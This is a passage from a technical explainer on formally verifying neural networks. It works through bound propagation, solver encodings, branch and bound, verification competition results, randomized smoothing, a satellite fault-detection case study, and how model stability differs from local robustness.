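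Developers can also estimate how often the property fails by testing a random sample instead of covering every input. If they draw 1,000 pictures at random from service conditions and the verifier succeeds on all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it would fail on no more than 0.3 percent of pictures in service. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that still allows one such failure every 33 seconds on average, though the network may classify most of those pictures correctly. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the underlying formula for random searches. If a fraction p of inputs violates a property, N independent samples miss all the violations with probability (1 − p) to the power N. With p at 0.1 percent and N at 1,000, the probability of missing them all is 37 percent.

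Such estimates also depend on the sample being representative. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On MNIST, the standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.057 percentage points. A verifier could prove robustness for ε = 0.007 at an average of 54.3 percent of 100 test inputs, but this share had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

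Le and Cao argue that if a developer uses the test inputs to choose the best network to deploy, that network's score on them is no longer a fair estimate. They split the inputs into halves of 50 and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on images of frost on Mars. Some of that weakness is probably due to chance, because there were so few networks and inputs. Still, a developer who picks the best of ten networks should verify it again on fresh inputs.

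Certified accuracy can change drastically with ε. In the same MNIST experiment, the average share of proved inputs fell from 81.6 percent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible ε does not reflect a network's real robustness, while a very large one includes inputs that should be classified differently. It is best to derive ε from measured disturbances before running the verifier, much as EASA asks developers to use representative disturbances when they check stability. These measurements set the lower limit for ε, and the upper limit depends on how far apart the classes are.

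Because of these gaps, Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates will amount to "security theater" and lead users to drop other safeguards. They acknowledge the opposing view that a partial guarantee is still an improvement. They support their concern about users' behavior with argument rather than measurements. That concern justifies stating the inputs, the perturbation set and ε next to every certified accuracy, but it is a weak reason to do without the proofs.

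### How high certified accuracy can go

A certified accuracy of 60 percent leaves 40 percent of test inputs without a proof, and researchers disagree about whether better methods can close the gap. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs an artificial task in which any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under perturbation. The conflict seems less severe for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured four image collections and found that images of different classes were three to seven times as far apart as the usual ε. In MNIST, the closest training images of different digits were 0.737 apart. An accurate classifier can therefore be robust at every training image for the usual ε of 0.1, but not for 0.4, because the perturbation sets around the closest pair would overlap.

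Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reply that labels are themselves uncertain. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Given this uncertainty, they calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, cannot exceed 67.49 percent. The best certified accuracy had risen from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023, which would leave little room for improvement. The limit depends on an estimate of how much the classes overlap, which nobody can observe directly.

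Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that people are usually both accurate and robust, so such classifiers should exist. They attribute the difficulty of training one to a lack of data. In one theoretical setting, an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. Their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10 also found that the amount of training data was the main influence on robustness. If they are right, more training images should raise certified accuracy, but not above the limit that Zhang and Sun describe, because that limit comes from the overlap between the classes and applies to every classifier.

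## How local robustness is verified

For the small network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, x1 runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. A verifier has to show that the margin, y, stays above 0 throughout this square. This is true because the robust radius is 0.5, but the verifier is not given that radius, so it has to compute a lower bound for y.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method works forward from the inputs and gives every number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value.

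- x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and 1.3 + 0.8 = 2.1. Both limits are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and h1 lies between 0.9 and 2.1.
- x1 - x2 lies between 0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1 and 1.3 - 0.2 = 1.1. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.1.
- y = h1 - h2 is therefore at least 0.9 - 1.1 = -0.2.

This limit is below 0, so the verifier returns "unknown". The limit is loose because it combines h1 = 0.9, which occurs only at (0.7, 0.2), with h2 = 1.1, which occurs only at (1.3, 0.2).

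The same procedure works for a network of any depth. For each weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of the inputs with negative weights. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, the calculation at each layer doesn't account for how the inputs depend on one another, so the intervals usually widen from layer to layer. Developers can counteract this by including interval bounds in the training objective, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

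### Linear bounds

A tighter method tracks how each value depends on x1 and x2. Since x1 + x2 is positive throughout this square, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. The other ReLU is harder because x1 - x2 can have either sign, so its input range includes the bend at 0.

A straight line can enclose the bent graph from above. When x1 - x2 is -0.1, h2 is 0, and when x1 - x2 is 1.1, h2 is 1.1. The line through these two points has a slope of 1.1/1.2 = 11/12 and never drops below the graph between them:

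h2 ≤ 11/12 × (x1 - x2 + 0.1)

Substituting this into y = h1 - h2 gives

y ≥ x1 + x2 - 11/12 × (x1 - x2 + 0.1) = 1/12 × x1 + 23/12 × x2 - 11/120

Both weights are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, where it equals 0.0583 + 0.3833 - 0.0917 = 0.35. This is above 0, which proves the claim. The true value of y at that point is 0.4. The bound is 0.05 lower because the line allows h2 to be 0.55 there, when it is really 0.5.

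CROWN and DeepPoly extend this idea to networks with many layers. They start from the output and replace each ReLU with a line above or below its graph, depending on the sign of the ReLU's weight. They then substitute backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. The lines depend on limits on the sum entering each ReLU, which both methods compute first, in the same way.

The verifier can choose which line to use below the graph. For h2, it can use any line α × (x1 - x2) with α between 0 and 1. To find an upper limit on y, it needs a lower limit on h2. Setting α = 0 gives y ≤ 2.1, while α = 1 gives y ≤ 1.6, which is the true maximum. In a large network, the best slopes are not obvious, so a version called α-CROWN starts with a guess and gradually improves all the slopes, much as training improves weights.

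Other tools use different shapes to enclose the possible values. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are like boxes with slanted sides, while nnenum and NNV use star sets, which are defined by linear constraints. All of these tools trade precision against computing time.

### Splitting on a ReLU

To find the exact minimum, a verifier can split the problem on whether h2 is active, meaning that its ReLU passes the sum through.

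- If x1 - x2 is 0 or more, h2 = x1 - x2 and y = 2 × x2. Since x2 is at least 0.2, y is at least 0.4.
- If x1 - x2 is 0 or less, h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2. In this case x2 is at least as large as x1, which is at least 0.7, so y is at least 1.4.

The smaller of the two limits is 0.4, and the network reaches it at (1, 0.2), so it is the exact minimum. There is no need to split h1 into cases because its sum is always positive. Researchers call a ReLU stable if the same case applies throughout the perturbation set. Otherwise, the ReLU is unstable and adds cases to check.

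The limits also show how far each method can go. The formulas in this table hold for ε between 0.25 and 0.5.

| Method | Lower limit on y | At ε = 0.3 | Proves the claim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 - 4ε | -0.2 | ε below 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 1.25 - 3ε | 0.35 | ε below about 0.417 |
| Splitting on h2 | 1 - 2ε | 0.4 | ε below 0.5 |

At ε = 0.45, for example, linear bounds give a lower bound of -0.1 on y and so cannot prove the claim, although y never drops below 0.1. The largest ε for which a developer reports proven robustness therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

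### Encodings for constraint solvers

A developer can also verify the claim by searching for a counterexample. The developer describes the network as a set of constraints, adds the constraint that the claim is false, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them all. Any such values include a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the claim is true.

For the small network, the constraints are the ranges of x1 and x2, the equation y = h1 - h2, the two ReLUs, and y ≤ 0. All of these are linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, handles linear constraints efficiently, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends it to ReLUs. A general-purpose solver may split on every ReLU, but Reluplex postpones the splits. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values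 that violate the ReLU.

On the small network, Reluplex might first try x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 1.1. These values satisfy the linear constraints and give y = -0.2, but the ReLUs would output 1.5 and 0.5 for these inputs. The algorithm tries to repair such mismatches one at a time and splits on a ReLU only if it has to. If it splits on h2, the active case requires 2 × x2 ≤ 0, but x2 is at least 0.2. The inactive case requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but that sum is at least 0.9. Neither case has a solution, so the alarm stays on. Marabou, a later tool from the same line of research, also uses constraint solving and supports many more kinds of network.

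Mixed-integer programming represents each unstable ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1. If that variable is a, the constraints for h2 are:

- h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x1 - x2
- h2 ≤ 1.1 × a
- h2 ≤ x1 - x2 + 0.1 × (1 - a)

Setting a = 1 forces h2 to equal x1 - x2, and setting a = 0 forces it to be 0. A solver that minimises y under these constraints finds 0.4. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow h2 to be as large as 11/12 × (x1 - x2 + 0.1), the linear bound from before. Solvers use this relaxed problem to discard cases early. The constants 1.1 and 0.1 come from the interval limits on x1 - x2, so narrower limits make the relaxation tighter and the search shorter.

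### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers first find a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, using a method that is quick to compute. If the result is inconclusive, they split the problem into two parts (branching) and bound each part separately. They discard any part whose lower bound is above 0 and keep splitting the others. The search ends when no parts remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

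One way to split is to divide the range of an input. If a verifier cuts the square at x1 = 1, interval bounds are enough to prove the claim:

- For x1 from 0.7 to 1, h1 is at least 0.9 and h2 is at most 0.8, so y is at least 0.1.
- For x1 from 1 to 1.3, h1 is at least 1.2 and h2 is at most 1.1, so y is again at least 0.1.

Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. With hundreds of pixels, halving a single range barely improves the bounds, so verifiers split on unstable ReLUs instead. According to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

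Splitting on a ReLU gives the verifier an extra fact about each part. When h2 is inactive, for example, x1 - x2 is 0 or less. Plain bound propagation over the square ignores this and gives y = x1 + x2 ≥ 0.9. A method called β-CROWN uses it by adding β × (x1 - x2) for some β of 0 or more. The added term cannot be positive, so

y ≥ x1 + x2 + β × (x1 - x2)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2 × x1, which is at least 1.4, the exact minimum for this case. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the α slopes and β values to improve its bounds, and runs the calculations on a GPU.

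The order of the splits matters because a good first split can make many later ones unnecessary. Davis et al. (2026) study lookahead, in which a verifier tries candidate splits and compares the results before choosing one. They report consistent speedups in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers, recording combinations of ReLU cases that led to contradictions so that it doesn't try them again. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to remove parts of the domain that the verifier no longer has to examine. The α,β-CROWN team says this reduced running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

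### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the counterexample itself is the evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because every problem in NP can be translated into any of them. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also be used to solve thousands of scheduling, packing and logic problems quickly. Nobody has found such a verifier, and most researchers think none exists.

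One of the competition benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe translates logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into networks. Each network has one hidden layer and one input per variable. One output reaches 1 if the inputs make the formula true, and a second output rises above 0 if any input is something other than 0 or 1. Deciding whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0 is the same as deciding whether the formula can be true.

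*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) finds flaws in the original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues, but no reason to doubt the result. One flaw concerns the length of counterexamples. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which might need infinitely many digits, so the proof has to show that whenever a counterexample exists, a reasonably short one does too. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs the proof and shows that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer.

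This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, known as ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs. Verification times in those tests ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within 116 seconds. Three tools also solved all 100 translated logic formulas, although the weakest tool solved only 10.

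NP-completeness doesn't slow down interval or linear bounds, since they can return "unknown". But it makes faster hardware a poor long-term solution for exact verification, because ten more unstable ReLUs can multiply the number of cases by 1,024, which no ordinary upgrade will make up for.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unstable ReLUs. On a competition benchmark built with this program, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7 percent of the problems, PyRAT 35 percent and nnenum 10.9 percent. A developer who wants proofs can therefore benefit from choosing a network with few unstable ReLUs, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

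### Results of the verification competition

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best public comparison of these tools. It scheduled its 2026 round for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon, but the detailed results here are from 2025. Eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a choice between more processor cores and a GPU. The time limits for the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours, so most individual limits were short.

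α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. In the regular track, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95 percent, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092. The overall share is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark with very small networks. Individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
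|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
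| VGG16 (large photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

Parameters are the weights and other constants learned during training. The last three benchmarks use convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

These shares are not certified accuracies, partly because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes the remaining problems harder than average. A problem also counts as solved when the verifier shows that the network is not robust. On a traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples.

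The winner's lead should also be treated with some caution, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed, alone or with others, at least seven of the 25 benchmarks, including the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer ones. The teams also tuned their tools to the benchmarks before the organisers generated the final problems, so a developer who uses these tools on a network they weren't tuned for may get worse results, at least at first.

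One of the team's benchmarks tests soundness using networks that each have a counterexample ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA 18. The organisers scored the competition twice, because rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. The 30 false proofs earned points when the organisers required an exact violation, but incurred penalties when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

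Verification is also available in ordinary engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains the ACAS Xu proofs step by step for users of the company's 2026 release.

### Networks that remain too large

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem but only 62.5 percent of the problems for transformers less than a thousandth of VGG16's size. In some of the VGG16 problems, only a single pixel could vary, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. In the transformer problems, all 3,072 inputs could change by up to 1/255. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another, and linear bounds are much looser for a product than for a ReLU.

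The transformers in the competition were already simplified to two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that relate different regions of the image to one another), and their designers had replaced one kind of normalisation with another that is easier to analyse. They classified only about 60 percent of small photographs correctly. A standard vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as these networks. The proposers had removed both the easiest problems and those with known counterexamples, so 62.5 percent understates what the tools can do on these small networks, but the result still gives little hope for full-sized ones.

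Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, also had to be made smaller. For a benchmark based on the detector YOLOv2, the proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images 52 pixels wide. α,β-CROWN solved 84.7 percent of the benchmark's problems.

Large language models are even further beyond what verifiers can handle. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies the list. The verifiers examined only the second network. The benchmark's proposers rephrased each sentence in many ways, ran the language model on every version, and took the smallest box around the results as the perturbation set. A proof for this box does not cover a rephrasing that the language model places outside it.

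Developers who need a proof for a large network can verify a smaller part of it, as safeNLP does, or let only a few quantities vary, such as brightness and contrast. Certificates based on the Lipschitz constant avoid the search through cases, though they are often loose. Developers can also settle for a statistical guarantee.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a new classifier built from the original network. This smoothed classifier chooses the class that the network would give most often over all possible random noise added to the input. The noise is drawn independently for each pixel or reading from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To estimate the most frequent class, the developer runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and counts the answers.

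Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change of Euclidean length below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) - Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability of the most common class under noise, and pB is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is -1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

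The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. This overlap limits how much the probability of each class can change. At (1, 0.5), the small network's alarm stays on with a probability of about 0.84 under noise with σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of about 0.49. The original alarm has an exact radius of 0.5, but the 0.49 is a guarantee only for the smoothed alarm.

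This approach needs no analysis of the network's layers, so it works for any classifier that a developer can run often enough. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 percent for changes of Euclidean length below 0.5. That was far beyond what the exact methods of the time could handle. But a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in each picture, alters each value by only about 0.0013, or about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

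Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a large network, so developers estimate them from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the developer can be 99.9 percent confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to 1.91. Unlike a proof by bounds or splitting, this guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

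The device also has to run the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee applies only to that classifier. A vote among 100 noisy copies of the input takes about 100 times as much computation as a single answer, a serious drawback when deadlines are short. The vote can differ from the true majority when two classes are close, so the system needs an option to give no answer.

Statistical results should be kept separate from proofs. NNV's developers entered the 2025 competition with several methods, including one that offers only probabilistic guarantees on large networks. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 claims as true, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must disagree on at least 19 claims. The organisers marked exactly 19 of NNV's results as wrong when they allowed the small tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which method NNV used on this benchmark,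 but it would be misleading to count all 190 results (95 percent) as proofs.

### A case study on spacecraft reaction wheels

The software around a neural network may be too large for an exact proof, even when the network itself is small enough. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies software that detects faults in reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn a satellite. The software uses measurements of spin rate and estimates of friction to recognise four kinds of fault, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. It handles A and B with simple thresholds. For C and D, it summarises the changes in friction as histograms and passes each one to a neural network with a single hidden layer of 10 ReLUs.

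The network had so few ReLUs that Marabou could always find either a proof or a counterexample. However, the researchers could not calculate the perturbation set, which would contain every histogram that a given amount of noise might produce. Noise affects the original measurements, and the Python code that converts them into the network's input histogram is too complex for existing verification tools.

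Instead, they estimated the set. For each series of measurements, they:

1. applied a disturbance 10 times to get 10 altered versions;
2. computed the histogram for each version;
3. took the lowest and highest value in each bar of the histogram as the limits of a box;
4. asked Marabou three questions, one for each other class, about whether any histogram in the box would get that class.

They repeated this for six kinds of disturbance: Gaussian, uniform and Poisson noise, a slow drift, a change of scale, and missing data. They used only series that the software had classified correctly, including 300 without fault C and 300 without fault D.

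Removing between 0.1 and 50 percent of the measurements made little difference to the networks' classifications for most classes. The networks were much more sensitive to scale, and changes of more than 2 percent strongly affected the classification. Uniform noise did less harm than Gaussian or Poisson noise of similar power. In one example with Gaussian noise of 0.5 percent, Marabou found a histogram in the box that changed the classification of a type C fault from urgency level 1 to level 2.

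Such a mistake matters less than missing the fault altogether. When the researchers counted only changes between "fault" and "no fault", the results improved for every disturbance, and the networks were quite robust even to changes of scale. Under strong Poisson noise, however, the risk of missed faults still reached 100 percent in the worst case.

Marabou's answers are exact for each box, but Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the box can leave out histograms that noise would produce and include others that it never would. They chose 10 versions because more made little difference to the box but took much longer. Even so, if the height of a bar varies continuously, an eleventh version has a 2 in 11 (18 percent) chance of falling outside the range of the first ten for that bar alone. Many such versions may fall only slightly outside, but a proof for the box does not cover them. A counterexample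 also needs checking, because it may be a histogram that no real series of measurements would produce.

The researchers also looked for larger regions where the answer is certain. For fault C at urgency level 1, for example, they set an upper limit for each bar and required the weighted sum of the bars to lie between 1.32 and 1.83. They proved that every histogram meeting these conditions gets the right class. In their data, 11 percent of the level 1 histograms did not meet these conditions. They found similar regions for level 3 and for the absence of fault C, but none for level 2 or for any class of fault D. Software on board the satellite could check these conditions with a few additions and comparisons, and flag any histogram outside the proven regions.

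## What model stability means and how it differs from local robustness

Local robustness applies to decisions, such as whether the small network's alarm stays on or which fault the satellite software reports. Many networks instead output a quantity, which can change a lot without crossing any threshold. Model stability limits that change throughout the ODD.

### The definition

The developer first fixes two numbers. The noise bound δ (delta) is the largest input change that noise can cause, and the tolerance τ (tau) is the largest output change that the rest of the system can accept. A model f is stable for δ and τ if

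|f(x') - f(x)| ≤ τ

for every x in the ODD and every x' within δ of x. For a model with several outputs, the left-hand side is usually the largest change in any of them. If the inputs have different units, the developer can scale them so that a change of 1 means the largest error of each sensor.

EASA gives almost the same formula in its glossary, but uses ε for the output tolerance, whereas robustness researchers use it for the input distance. The glossary does not specify how to choose ε or δ, the limit on the input disturbance. If the developer could choose δ after ε, and make it as small as they liked, the formula would only rule out jumps in the output, which no ReLU network has. EASA's condition that the disturbance be representative of the ODD prevents the developer from choosing δ this way.

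For the small network, y is 2 × x2, x1 + x2, x2 - x1 or 0, depending on which ReLUs are active. If each input changes by at most δ, each of these formulas changes by at most 2δ. The same limit holds when x and x' fall under different formulas. Neighbouring formulas give the same value where they meet, so the changes along the line from x to x' add up to at most 2δ. The network is therefore stable for noise of 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.6, or for noise of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.2.

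The definition compares a noisy reading with the true value, but two noisy readings can be further from each other than either is from the true value. Suppose an error of half a degree may change the engine-part estimate by up to 20 hours. One reading that is half a degree too low and another that is half a degree too high can give estimates 40 hours apart for the same part.

Noise can also push a reading out of the ODD, but EASA's formula takes x and x' from the same set. If that set is the small network's ODD, where x2 goes up to 1, the formula doesn't cover a reading of x2 = 1.1. The developer can fix this by widening the set by δ.

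A network that always estimates 500 hours is stable even with a tolerance of 0, so stability, like robustness, does not by itself show that a network is good. A tolerance can also be too strict for the task. If a difference of half a degree shortens a part's life by 30 hours, a network whose estimate changes by at most 20 hours must be wrong by at least 5 hours at one of the two temperatures. For this reason, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, recommends stability properties for tasks where the expected behaviour is regular and advises against them for chaotic systems.

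### Relative limits and Lipschitz constants

Some sensors have errors that grow with the reading. For these, the developer can express the limits as percentages, for example by requiring that the output change by at most 5 percent when each input changes by at most 5 percent. The small network meets this requirement everywhere in its ODD.

Percentage limits work badly near zero. Five percent of a zero reading is zero, so the claim covers no error there, although a real sensor has some noise at every reading. Combining a fixed noise bound with a relative tolerance doesn't work either. At (1, 0), y is 0, so a relative tolerance allows no change in y, and any change in x2 violates it. Adding a small fixed amount to each percentage limit solves both problems.

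The Lipschitz version covers all noise levels at once. It requires that

|f(x') - f(x)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x')

for every pair of inputs in the region. The smallest L for which this is true is the Lipschitz constant. For the small network it is 2. A network with Lipschitz constant L is stable for every δ, with a tolerance of L × δ, so the developer doesn't need a new proof if a better sensor halves the noise.

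A stable network does not necessarily have a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.6 when one input moves by 0.001, and is flat everywhere else. Like the small network, it is stable for noise of 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.6, but its Lipschitz constant is at least 600. This might not bother a maintenance planner, who has already accepted changes of 0.6. It would matter to the designer of a control system, because a tiny vibration could make the output flicker. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out that many kinds of network always have a finite Lipschitz constant, so its size is what matters.

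### Other meanings of the word

Authors and standards bodies use "stability" for different properties. ISO/IEC distinguishes stability, the extent to which the output remains the same when inputs change, from sensitivity, the extent to which it varies. A classifier meets ISO/IEC's stability criterion if its decision is the same for every input in some domain. If that domain is a perturbation set around one input, this is local robustness. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity better suited to networks that estimate quantities, and says developers usually express it as a limit on how much the output varies. If an engineer proves that the engine-part estimate changes by at most 20 hours, the model is therefore stable in EASA's terms, but in ISO/IEC's terms it meets a sensitivity criterion.

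A note in the published standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative," which contradicts the definition directly above it. This is probably a drafting mistake, because ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the same standard explained sensitivity as responding to informative changes. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft of the next part of the series separates the terms more clearly. In that draft, stability means that the output doesn't change at all, and sensitivity means that it stays within a certain neighbourhood.

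Longuet and colleagues report that the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 also uses "stability" to mean local robustness. If the final standard keeps this wording, a company could prove "stability" in that sense at selected inputs and still have to give EASA evidence of how much the model's outputs change over the whole ODD.

In the university lecture *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) calls local robustness "local prediction stability". This term is clearer because it specifies what stays the same and where.

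| Source | Term | Meaning | Closest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Stability of the model | Small input changes cause only small output changes | Model stability |
| EASA | Stability of the learning algorithm | Disturbing the training data doesn't change the resulting model much | Learning-algorithm stability |
| ISO/IEC, 2023 | Stability | The output or decision stays the same throughout a domain | Local robustness, if the domain surrounds one input |
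| ISO/IEC, 2023 | Sensitivity | The output varies by a certain amount, usually with a limit | Model stability |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, according to Longuet and colleagues | Stability | The class stays the same under a given disturbance | Local robustness |
| Urban | Local prediction stability | The class stays the same near one input | Local robustness |
| Control engineering | Stability of a loop | The system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance | Neither |

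Urban also describes the stability of a saliency map, which shows how strongly each input influences the output. In the small network, moving from (1, 0.95) to (0.95, 1) changes y only from 1.9 to 1.95, and the alarm stays on. But at the first input only x2 affects y, while at the second x1 and x2 affect it equally. So a network can be robust and stable even when the explanation of its output changes substantially.

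### Stability of a control loop

Control engineers treat stability as a property of the whole loop of controller, machine and sensors. Suppose the small network steers an aircraft. The input x2 is the heading error, x1 stays at 1, and each step of the loop subtracts g × y from the error, where g measures how strongly the aircraft responds. For errors between -1 and 1, y is 2 × x2, so each step multiplies the error by 1 - 2g.

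If g is 0.4, an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02 and then to 0.004, so the loop is stable. If g is 1.1, the same error becomes -0.12, then 0.144, then -0.173, and the aircraft swings further off course each time. The network and its Lipschitz constant of 2 are the same in both cases, so model stability can't show that a loop is stable without a description of the rest of the loop.

A control loop can also behave well without model stability. A thermostat switches from off to on after a tiny change in temperature, but it keeps the room close to the set temperature. Conversely, a controller that always outputs 0 is perfectly stable as a model but never corrects any error.

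ISO/IEC's closest property is reachability, which concerns whether the system can enter a given set of states, such as a collision. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC treats it as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the network runs in a loop, so that each input depends on earlier outputs. Proving reachability requires models of both the network and its environment. Reachability isn't quite the same as a return to equilibrium. For example, with g at 1.1 and a starting error of 0.1, the error stays below 0.5 for eight steps and exceeds it on the ninth, so a proof that covers only eight steps would succeed even though the loop is unstable.

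### Neither property implies the other

EASA's model stability is a different property from local robustness, although many authors use "stability" to mean local robustness. The small network provides examples of each property holding without the other.

The proofs in the previous section showed that the network is locally robust around (1, 0.5), because the alarm stays on for noise of up to 0.3. But under that noise, y can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, as much as 0.6 from its original value of 1. If another device uses y and can tolerate a change of only 0.5, the network isn't stable enough for that device.

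The network is stable within a tolerance of 0.2 but isn't locally robust at (1, 0.05). Without noise, y is 0.1 at this input. With noise of 0.1, y stays between -0.1 and 0.3, so it moves by at most 0.2, and the same limit holds everywhere else in the ODD. But the noise can also lower x2 to 0 or below, which sets off the alarm.

Rescaling the output shows the difference between these properties even more clearly. If a developer multiplies y by 1,000, the alarm responds to every input as before, and every proof of local robustness remains valid, but noise of 0.3 can now change y by 600. Dividing y by 1,000 would bring its changes within almost any tolerance without making the alarm more reliable. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only in the units the rest of the system uses.

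### When stability implies robustness

Stability implies local robustness at inputs that are far enough from a boundary between classes. The margin of "alarm" in the small network is y. If noise can change y by at most τ, and y is greater than τ at some input, then y stays above 0 and the alarm stays on. At (1, 0.5), y is 1 and noise of 0.3 can change it by at most 0.6, which proves robustness there without a separate search. At (1, 0.05), y is 0.1 and noise of 0.1 can change it by up to 0.2, so the argument does not show whether the model is robust there.

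A classifier with several scores needs a larger margin because two scores can move in opposite directions. If the top two scores are 5.0 and 4.5, and noise can change each by up to 0.3, they could become 4.7 and 4.8, which would change the decision. If each score can move by up to τ, the margin has to exceed 2τ.

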